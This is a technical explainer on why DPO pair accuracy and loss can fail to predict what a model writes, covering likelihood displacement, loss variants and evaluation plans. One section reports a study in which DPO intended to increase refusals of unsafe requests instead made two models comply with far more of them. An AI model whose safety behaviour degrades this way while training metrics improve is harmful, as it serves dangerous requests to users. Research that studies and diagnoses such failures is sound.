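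All three results have exactly the same margin, loss and accuracy. The chosen reward is +0.09 for the last result and −0.03 for the first two, but nothing in the log distinguishes the first two from each other.

### How far chosen responses fall

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Tang and colleagues also saw chosen responses lose probability in their offline runs.

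The fall can be very large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows GPT-2 Medium through 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from HH-RLHF and gives these average log-probabilities:

| Pass | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats, which made them more than $10^{26}$ times less likely, while the gap grew by 117 nats. Few teams would train for so long, but displacement also appears in ordinary runs and on unseen pairs. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B for one pass over UltraFeedback and found that both chosen and rejected responses in the test set lost probability on average. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined.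 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

Whether a drop in the chosen response's probability is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. DPO often improves general instruction following, so they suggest that displacement is often benign there.

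### Training "No" over "Never"

To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues studied one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After ordinary fine-tuning, they ran 100 DPO steps on one pair, with beta set to 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
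|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

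The step-by-step results are less alarming than the table. They show that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but in this setting the effect was mostly temporary. In the OLMo runs with "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained probability in all eight stable runs by step 5, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, nearly all the gain had gone to "no" and "No" with a leading space, and it was still there at step 100. With Gemma and Llama, tokens with a different meaning were among the biggest gainers in only a few runs, and only at step 5.

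### Why similar responses are a problem

A model's last layer stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$. The token's logit, its score before the scores become probabilities, is the inner product of $W_z$ with the representation $h$ of the text so far. For a single-token pair, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so each token's logit changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

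What the two answers share cancels out of the difference. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the direction that separates them may have little to do with negation.

In an invented example, each token's vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), which means less emphasis. If $h$ starts at (0.5, 0) and moves in that direction while the token vectors stay fixed, the probabilities change as follows.

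| Shift of "No" against "Never" (nats) | No | Never | Yes | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% | no |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% | yes |
| 2 | 47% | 6% | 47% | yes |
| 3 | 27% | 1% | 72% | yes |

The probability of "No" rises at first, while "Never" still has probability to lose. It then falls as probability moves to "Yes", which carries no emphasis. Razin and colleagues prove that with one single-token pair, the chosen token's probability cannot fall if $h$ stays fixed and only the token vectors change. Displacement therefore comes from changing $h$, the representation that all the possible answers share.

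Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, found the same rise and fall in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the pairs. The chosen responses became more likely early in training and less likely later, and the two unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mild when both responses in each pair started with fairly high probability, as they would with on-policy pairs.

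They explain this by comparing the gradients of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y^-)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y^+)} = -\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}$$

As the rejected response becomes rare, the ratio of its gradient to the chosen response's gradient grows without limit, and they conclude that DPO eventually only suppresses rejected responses. But the ratio grows only because the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. Their other point, that the chosen response's probability falls along with the rejected one's because the two responses share tokens and patterns, seems more important.

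For responses of any length, a small step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

$$\big\|\nabla \log \pi(y^+)\big\|^2 - \big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y^+),\, \nabla \log \pi(y^-) \big\rangle$$

The first term is the effect of pushing the chosen response up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. The chosen response loses probability if the side effect is larger. Razin and colleagues turned this into a score that needs no gradients, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's hidden representations over all positions in the chosen response and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

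$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

They trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In groups with low scores, the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict displacement.

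The company reports team can remove most shortcuts by changing one figure in a clean summary, but this also makes the two responses nearly identical to the model. The two terms in the gradient formula then almost cancel, so the pair does little to keep the probability of its own chosen summary from falling, and training on other pairs can easily lower it. None of these studies tested pairs that differ by a single factual error.

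### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues also tested displacement on full responses, in a run meant to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself. A judge model classified the responses, and refusals counted as better than non-refusals. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one. They then trained for one pass over 85% of the prompts.

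| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. The loss went down, but both models complied with far more unsafe requests. All the pairs were on-policy, so a mismatch with the model's own text can't explain the increase. But in more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never". The researchers had also picked the highest learning rate at which the loss ended below its starting value, so a lower rate might do less damage.

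Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. That left roughly 18 pairs, fewer than one training batch of 32, so the model also trained much less. Less training would explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. Off-policy pairs of clear refusals and clear non-refusals, written by other models, also avoided the drop seen with on-policy pairs that lacked this contrast, although the learning rate was lower.

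### Margins without a limit

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein et al., 2025) examines where DPO would end up if training continued indefinitely. Most datasets label each pair only once, so they contain no conflicting labels for the same pair. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and implicit rewards tend towards infinity.

If every response has its own adjustable parameter and appears in only one pair, a policy is provably optimal as long as it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response more than zero. Such a policy can put almost all its probability on text that never appeared in the data. Beta can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies are optimal.

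In an even simpler model that ignores word order, they could work out which text becomes more probable. Probability moves from the chosen response to text that repeats only the token most overrepresented in the chosen response compared with the rejected one. Geng and colleagues' model, which turned nearly every word into a heading, behaved similarly, though real language models are far more complicated than the one that ignores word order.

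One proposed remedy is to train a separate reward model first and then fit the policy's implicit rewards to that model's scores, which gives each margin a finite target. This method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and much better on biased data.

### A reversed preference

Displacement depends on the path that training takes. The three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO can also fail at the exact minimum of its loss, even if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This happens because a model with a limited number of parameters can't adjust every response independently.

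The responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

At the start $\theta$ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, and people usually prefer the first. DPO therefore raises $\theta$, which correctly puts the first response above the third. But raising $\theta$ also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three.

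With beta at 2 and only these comparisons in the data, DPO settles at $\theta$ = 0.5. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 19%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. DPO also reverses the order of the first two responses. RLHF with the same policy and an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward.

A language model has billions of parameters, but it could write far more texts than that, so the same limitation applies. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's reward during training to account for differences the policy can't represent.

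### Same error, reworded error or broken text

If the freed probability goes to what the model already writes, an error could remain unchanged. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this shift "squeezing". When a gradient step lowers one token's log-probability, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

Suppose that at some point in a rejected summary written by another model, the model being trained gives one wrong figure a probability of 90%, the correct figure 8%, and the wrong figure in the rejected summary 2%. If the chosen summary is worded differently, nothing raises the correct figure's probability at this point. A single step large enough to cut the rejected figure to 0.3% then raises the other wrong figure to 96% and lowers the correct one to about 4%. This follows from the algebra of a single position, but it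 is still an inference that errors persist through whole training runs in this way.

The claim that an error returns in new words is also an inference, though some indirect evidence supports it. In the experiment with agreement prompts described under the second explanation, the implicit reward ranked only 1.9% of paraphrased pairs correctly, so paraphrased disagreement had nearly always gained probability relative to paraphrased agreement. But that experiment scored supplied texts, not the model's own outputs.

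The refusal experiment measured worse outputs directly in samples, and BramVanroy's run also produced broken text, though the cause is unknown. These cases show that outputs can get worse while the loss improves, but not that displacement explains a run whose outputs have hardly changed.

### Changing the loss

The most common repairs penalize a drop in the chosen response's probability. DPO applies $-\log\sigma$ to $\hat r^+ - \hat r^-$, where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The repairs change this loss as follows.

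- A likelihood term adds $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response.
- DPO-Positive subtracts $\lambda \max(0, -\hat r^+)$ from the margin, a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model.
- DPO-Shift multiplies $\hat r^-$ by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, so that a fall shared by both responses reduces the modified margin.

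Applied to the four-text example, with $\alpha$ = 1, $\lambda$ = 5 and $f$ = 0.95, they give these losses:

| Loss | Before training | Reworded error gains | Chosen summary gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| With likelihood term | 2.303 | 2.482 | 1.278 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.588 |

All three repairs give a lower loss to the result in which the chosen summary gains probability, but only the likelihood term gives the reworded error a higher loss than no training. None of them includes text outside the pair. If the four probabilities became 0.25, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10, the chosen summary would have gained probability and every loss in the table would have fallen, but the error rate would still be 65%.

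The likelihood term can dominate training, so that the run resembles fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Cho and colleagues note that with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, this term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and the imbalance grows with the margin. In the refusal experiment, adding the likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Cho and colleagues propose replacing the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's, which limits how much suppressing that response can lower the loss. For a single pair, this guarantees that the chosen response keeps a minimum fraction of its original probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

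In one comparison, DPO-Positive improved generation more than DPO did, but not pair accuracy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, after training on UltraFeedback. The share of correct generated answers rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. But on a test of whether the model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one, DPO-Positive improved on the untrained model slightly less than DPO did (6.1% against 8.2%).

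DPO-Shift makes chosen responses more probable but reduces reward accuracy. Yang and colleagues derive this trade-off for a single training step and confirm it on test data, where accuracy fell as $f$ got smaller. Accuracy fell only slightly at $f = 0.95$. At $f = 1.05$, which rewards lowering the probabilities of both responses together, the model soon produced unreadable text.

The effect on generation was mixed. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the answers, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with DPO-Shift at $f$ = 0.9 and 6.12 at $f$ = 0.5. With $f$ at 0.95, DPO-Shift lowered perplexity on the test set's chosen responses from DPO's 19.0 to 4.5, making the average token in them about four times as probable. But at that setting Llama scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below its DPO score, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88, the same as with DPO. Yang and colleagues also report that a judge preferred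 DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1, but they had asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to make such answers more likely.

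## When pair accuracy does predict generation, and what separates the explanations

Pair accuracy is still useful, even though changing the DPO loss can improve what a model writes without raising it. Measuring it takes almost no extra compute because the trainer already scores every pair, whereas measuring the target error rate requires new summaries and someone to check them. Pair accuracy can also reveal some failed runs. If a bug updates the reference model along with the policy, or cuts off both responses before the point where they differ, every margin stays at zero and so does the accuracy. It doesn't reveal swapped labels, because the trainer calculates accuracy from those same labels. In some settings, the model's writing improves as pair accuracy rises.

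### Early in training

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate at a series of checkpoints while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one pass over HH-RLHF. For the win rate, GPT-4 judged 500 responses to prompts from the training set. The two measures rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so a team that waited for it to stop improving would have trained for too long.

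They also varied the influence of the reference model, using a coefficient $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} + \gamma c \right) \right)$$

As before, $c$ is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. Setting it to 0 removes the reference model, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is positive exactly when the policy ranks the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely at the higher values, where the reference model had more influence.

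These results concern ranking accuracy, which improved only modestly in this run, not the reward accuracy in a DPO log. A team can't assume that its logged accuracy will track the win rate the same way. The early correlation is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two measures that improve with training will rise together, even if neither depends on the other. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages writing abilities the model learned in pretraining.

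### A preference that DPO did change

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) report a case in which DPO clearly changed what a model chose. They needed models with known preferences to study how models represent confidence internally, so they trained 50 adapters for Qwen3-8B. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model, whose original weights stay the same. Each adapter learned to pick one particular item, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five.

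Training took six passes through the pairs, with beta at 0.1. Jiang and colleagues then tested each adapter on 160 prompts whose other items had not appeared in training. On average, the model picked the preferred item 27% of the time before DPO and 88% afterwards.

That change did not require a very low loss. Going from 27% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 20, a shift of about 3 nats in log-odds. If the other items all lost probability in the same proportion, a typical pair would have a margin of only 0.3 and a loss of about 0.55.

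The training also affected outputs unrelated to lists, a side effect that accuracy on the item pairs could not have revealed. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Code written with other words did not change in this way.

The experiment shows that DPO can teach a choice that carries over to new prompts. But its main result is a selection rate, so it doesn't show how closely reward accuracy followed the change during training.

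### Why short answers narrow the gap

Suppose a model could give only two answers to a prompt, the chosen one and the rejected one. Its error rate $e$ before training would then be the reference model's probability of the rejected answer. If $e'$ is the error rate after training and $m$ is the pair's margin, then

$$\frac{e'}{1-e'} = \frac{e}{1-e}\, \exp(-m/\beta)$$

A positive margin now guarantees that the error rate has fallen on that prompt, so 100% accuracy would mean that it had fallen on every prompt in the dataset, though perhaps by very little. Only the first explanation, a shift too small to notice, could still account for unchanged outputs.

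The item lists come close to this case. The answer begins right after the prompt, so the model doesn't first write an opening that might differ from the one in the training pairs. The preferred word is the same in every pair, which makes the intended lesson the easiest to learn. The prompt also lists the acceptable answers, so anything else should have little probability.

Short answers alone don't make pair accuracy a good predictor of generation, though. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, each response was just a list of ten points, yet the model ranked nearly every pair correctly without writing one valid route. There were millions of possible lists, and the correct ones differed for each network. Even with single-word answers, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" temporarily made "Yes" more likely. Accuracy is most informative when there are few possible answers and the same lesson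 applies to all the prompts.

The team with the company reports could apply this by turning its pairs into short questions, such as "What was the revenue in 2024?", with the correct figure as the chosen answer and an invented one as the rejected answer. Accuracy on these pairs would be a better measure of how the model answers such questions, but the model might still invent as many figures in full summaries.

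### A lower loss and a worse model

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which measures of a model follow from preference data alone. They require a measure to score a response higher when people are more likely to prefer it, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only the win rate, with or without rescaling the preference probabilities, meets both requirements. Pair accuracy fails the second because it weights responses by how often they appear in the dataset, even if the model would almost never write them.

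Zhang and Ranganath illustrate the problem with three possible responses, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer A to C about 93% of the time. The starting model rarely writes A, the best response. Zhang and Ranganath compare two policies that training might produce. They calculate the loss by pairing a response from the policy with one from the starting model, so this is DPO with fresh samples and perfect knowledge of people's preferences.

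| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss at beta 1 | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50% |
| First policy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.686 | 51% |
| Second policy | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 78% |

Zhang and Ranganath report losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67% for the two policies, but the probabilities they state give the different values in the table. In both sets of figures, the first policy has the lower loss, yet people would prefer the second policy's output much more often. A team that judged the policies by loss would conclude that the second was worse than the starting model.

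The second policy's loss is high because it has almost stopped writing B, although people slightly prefer B to C. Comparisons of B with C make up only 10% of the total but contribute nearly 40% of the policy's loss. They affect the win rate much less because the preference is so slight.

This example shows that loss and win rate can disagree, and a small extension shows that reward accuracy and win rate can too. Of the three possible pairs, the first policy misorders only A and B, and the second misorders only B and C. Suppose the team builds its dataset by sampling both responses in each pair from the starting model and labeling the pair by majority preference. That model mostly writes B and C, so 69% of the pairs with two different responses compare B with C. The first policy's reward accuracy on this dataset is 83%, and the second's is only 31%.

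The two policies are constructed, and the example doesn't show that DPO would lead to either. But Zhang and Ranganath also drew thousands of random policies over the three responses and found many other cases where a lower loss went with a lower win rate, including when the starting model gave all three responses the same probability.

### Better discrimination or better generation

The same conflict appears in trained models. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, changed DPO so that stronger preferences get larger margins. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which one shows the clearer preference. The loss then trains the model to give the stronger pair a larger margin than the weaker one:

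$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big( m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}} \big)$$

During each step, the method holds $m_{\text{weak}}$ fixed and limits it to a set range, which keeps training stable. The comparisons in the main experiments come from UltraFeedback's scores instead of from annotators.

They matched the pairs in two ways. The first method used each pair equally often as the stronger of the two, so slight preferences got as much training as clear ones. The second matched pairs at random, so clear preferences were the stronger ones more often. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over six runs. The first win rate is from a reward model, and the second is the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2.0.

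| Training | Reward accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | | 11.7% |
| Each pair equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Pairs matched at random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Equal use of the pairs gave the best accuracy by almost 9 points, but random matching produced better writing. Random matching also beat plain DPO on both win rates at nearly the same accuracy. The pattern was the same on Llama 3.1 8B, where equal use had 82% accuracy and a 56% win rate, and random matching had 71% accuracy and a 63% win rate.

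This is more direct evidence about the DPO log than the ranking-accuracy results, because the accuracy here comes from the implicit reward. Chittepu and colleagues found that the model trained on each pair equally often got more of the close pairs right and fewer of the clear ones. Accuracy weights every pair equally, so a model can raise it by learning small and possibly noisy differences between responses. In another test, they used noisy labels that were most likely to be wrong on close comparisons. Increasing the noise raised this model's accuracy from 80.6% to 84.3% but left its win rate at 56%.

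The reward model that judged the responses agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time, but AlpacaEval ranked the two methods in the same order. Both methods produced better responses than plain DPO, so higher accuracy came with changed outputs. But the study shows that a team choosing between training methods by held-out accuracy could pick the wrong one.

### Is the objective or the data at fault?

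Zhang and Ranganath blame both the fixed dataset and the loss. With a fixed dataset, training can improve the ranking of the dataset's pairs while moving probability to bad responses outside it. But their three-response example fails even with fresh samples, so the loss must also be at fault. Chen and colleagues mainly blame the loss, while Curci and colleagues mainly blame pairs that always come from the same two models.

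Earlier results support both explanations. When Tang and colleagues changed only the source of the responses and kept the same loss, the model wrote better responses. In the tests of DPO-Positive and AuxDPO, the model gave more correct answers when only the loss changed and the pairs stayed the same.

Training on an objective that directly targets the win rate does not guarantee success. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with reinforcement learning on such objectives in 72 settings, and win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Using a perfect preference judge did not consistently help. The drop in training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective, the quality of the judge or beta did. Poor results may therefore be partly due to poor optimisation rather than a bad objective.

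If the second or third explanation is right, the problem is in the data, and better pairs should lower the target error rate even with the standard DPO loss. If the first or fourth is right, the same pairs could work with a larger shift or a different loss.

The team with the company reports could test these predictions with four datasets that use the same reports and the same kind of error. The datasets would differ in who wrote the summaries and in whether a style cue, such as bold figures, identified the chosen summary. The last two columns show what should happen to the target error rate if only one explanation is true.

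| Pairs | Written by | Style cue | Shortcut features | Text the model would not write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | other models | yes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Style-matched | another model | no | falls | unchanged |
| Own samples | the model itself | no | falls | falls |
| Own samples with bold added to the chosen ones | the model itself | yes | unchanged | falls |

The style-matched pairs and the model's own samples with added bold matter most, because the two explanations predict opposite results for them. Testing only ordinary pairs and the model's own samples could not tell the explanations apart, since using the model's own samples also removes any difference in authorship.

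The team would need to record accuracy and target error rate at the same checkpoints and compare the datasets at equal average margins. Otherwise, one dataset might seem to fail only because training had moved the model less. If the error rate stayed the same with all four datasets, tiny margins would point to the first explanation and large margins to the fourth. If the margins were large, the team could then repeat the runs with a loss that keeps the chosen responses from losing probability.

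### Are on-policy pairs enough?

Chen and colleagues recommend on-policy versions of DPO, and the experiments that applied the DPO loss to fresh samples support this recommendation. But it covers two different practices, sampling pairs from the model once before training and repeatedly sampling new pairs as the model changes.

Zhang and Ranganath give an example of how the first practice can fail. The starting model writes only A and B, so pairs sampled from it never include a third response, C. People prefer A to B, and C is far worse than either. Suppose training changes the probabilities from 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B to 0.04 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.95 for C. A's probability has fallen proportionally less than B's, so the margin is positive and the accuracy is 100%, but the model now writes the worst response 95% of the time.

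If the third explanation is right, pairs sampled once should produce most of the improvement, because they already match how the model writes. If the fourth is right, they should help at first, then stop helping as probability moves to errors they don't contain. Fresh pairs would include those new errors and mark them as rejected. To test which is right, the team could train for the same number of steps on stored pairs and on pairs it replaces every 20 steps, then sort the remaining errors into those that resemble the original rejected summaries and those that take a new form. A growing share of new forms in the stored run alone would support the fourth explanation, while equal progress in both runs would count against it. The run that taught models to refuse less already shows that stored pairs can fail badly even when they are sampled from the model itself.

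The model's own samples can also contain shortcuts. If the model gets each figure wrong 5% of the time, a summary with four figures has an error 19% of the time and one with twelve has an error 46% of the time, so the error-free summaries will tend to contain fewer figures. DPO could then lower the error rate by teaching the model to leave figures out, without making it better at copying them. The team can guard against this by pairing summaries with the same number of figures and by checking how many the trained model includes.

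Sometimes the model's own samples yield too few pairs in which only one response has the error. If 95% of its summaries contain an invented figure, only about one in ten random pairs will have one clean summary and one with an error. With eight samples per report, two thirds of the reports will still have no clean summary. A model that almost never avoids the error needs chosen responses from another source, or at least edited versions of its own.

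### Does more training close the gap?

Evidence is mixed on whether longer training helps when the shift is too small. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the win rate began to fall while the test loss was still improving. When Chittepu and colleagues trained plain DPO and three variants with margins for a second pass over UltraFeedback, held-out reward accuracy fell by between 2 and 3 points for all four. Win rates rose for two of the three variants, from 54.9% to 57.6% and from 53.7% to 59.5%, but fell for the third, from 61.3% to 56.1%.

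They also varied the amount of training in a smaller experiment with 7,500 preference pairs. They used each pair equally often and changed the number of comparisons per pair, so a run with 16 comparisons per pair had 16 times as much training data as a run with one.

| Comparisons per pair | Reward accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% |
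| 4 | 65% | 77% |
| 8 | 64% | 75% |
| 16 | 63% | 69% |

More training raised the win rate a great deal at first, although accuracy was already flat or falling. Past four comparisons per pair, the win rate fell too. The run with the highest accuracy had a win rate at least 9 points below that of the best run.

The formula for two possible answers gives a benchmark for a particular error. If the whole shift carries over to the model's summaries, an error rate of 30% should fall to about 14% after a shift of 1 nat and to about 2% after 3 nats. The team could sample summaries at several points in one long run and plot the error rate against the average margin divided by beta. If the first explanation is right, the results should follow the formula's curve at least roughly, though the fit may not be exact because prompts differ in how often they lead to errors.

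The other explanations predict that the results will deviate from the curve. If the model is learning a shortcut, the margins will grow while the error rate stays the same, and the summaries will contain more bold text or whatever else marks the chosen responses. If the pairs are unlike the model's own text, the margins will grow much faster on the training pairs than between clean and faulty summaries that the model wrote itself, and the style will not change in this way. If probability is moving elsewhere, the chosen rewards may turn negative, and the error rate may fall for a while before the errors return in new wording.

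A partial effect is also possible. Suppose the average margin is 0.3 at a beta of 0.1, a shift of 3 nats, and the error rate has fallen from 30% to 25%. The log-odds of a clean summary have risen by only 0.25 nats, so about a twelfth of the shift has reached the outputs. If that fraction stayed the same, cutting the error rate to 14% would take a margin of 1.2. Under the simplified single-pair model described earlier, that requires more than five times as many steps. Any shortcuts in the pairs would keep getting stronger during those steps, so the team would probably do better to change the pairs first.

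## Evaluations that reveal the gap before training is called finished

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe one of the closest published matches to the company reports example. They wanted a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests, and tried DPO three times without success. In one attempt, the reward margin in the training log reached 1.0, but the model's freely generated answers did not change. They call this margin perfect, but a margin has no upper limit, so 1.0 is a perfect score only for accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples eventually produced the refusals.

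A team can catch such a run while it is still going, but the work has to start before the first training step.

### Before the first step

The team first needs a definition of the error that two people would apply in the same way. For the company reports, a program could extract every figure from a summary, convert the units and search the report for the same figure. It would need a rule for correctly calculated figures, such as a growth rate, that may not appear in the report.

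The team should then label about a hundred summaries by hand and compare its labels with the program's. Suppose the program catches 90% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. If the true error rate fell from 40% to 20%, the measured rate would fall from 39% to 22%, which is close enough for most purposes. The measured rate would be more misleading if the program missed more errors as the summaries changed, so the team should also label a few summaries from later checkpoints.

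Once the checker works, the team measures the error rate in samples from the reference model. It should save all the samples with their labels, because some of the measurements below that need less compute use them.

The next check is a classifier that uses only length and style features. Curci and colleagues fitted theirs with logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation, with no prompt appearing in both training and test data. They reported AUROC, which compares chosen and rejected answers to different prompts. To get a number comparable with reward accuracy, the team can fit the classifier to the difference between the two responses in each pair. If it labels 93% of held-out pairs correctly, a logged accuracy of 95% is little evidence that the model has learned anything about invented figures. A low score is less informative, because the pairs may differ in a feature the team left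 out, such as the opening words.

Finally, the team sets aside three sets of prompts: a fixed sample of the training prompts, a fixed set of held-out prompts, and another set that it doesn't use until the end. *PragReST* (2026) follows a similar plan for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. It generates a new selection set, discards any row that also occurs in the training data, and scores every checkpoint of a model on the same rows. It doesn't use the test benchmarks to select checkpoints.

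### At every checkpoint

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) saves a checkpoint every 50 steps in DPO runs of 200 or 300 steps and chooses among them by task accuracy on a development set. Similar spacing would suit the company reports run, where logged accuracy passes 95% within about a hundred steps. At each checkpoint, the team generates a summary for every prompt in the two fixed sets and runs the checker on the summaries.

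Evaluation settings should match deployment, including the temperature, prompt template and length limit. Menezes and colleagues found that their model gave its own tokens an average probability of 0.656 with templates close to the one it had trained on, but only 0.347 with unfamiliar chat templates, where its answers became incoherent. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, an adapter trained without the agent's planning prompt but deployed with it lowered the average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. An evaluation that also left out the planning prompt could have missed this drop.

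A tight length limit can also make a wordier model look more accurate, because a summary that is cut off has fewer chances to include an invented figure. When Menezes and colleagues compared five models at a limit of 512 tokens, the limit cut off up to 32% of a model's responses, so they generated all the responses again at 1,024.

If the error rate falls only on the training prompts, the model has probably memorised facts about those reports. If it falls on neither prompt set, DPO has not taught the model to avoid the errors, even on reports whose correct figures were in the training data. The team should also record how many figures each summary contains, how long it is and whether the model produced a summary at all. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for example, plots the answer rate and average output length beside its quality scores across rounds of DPO.

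### Cheaper readings and what they miss

Scoring supplied text takes less compute than generating new text, so a team can score text more often than it samples from the model. The scores help explain why the error rate hasn't changed, but they can't replace measuring it.

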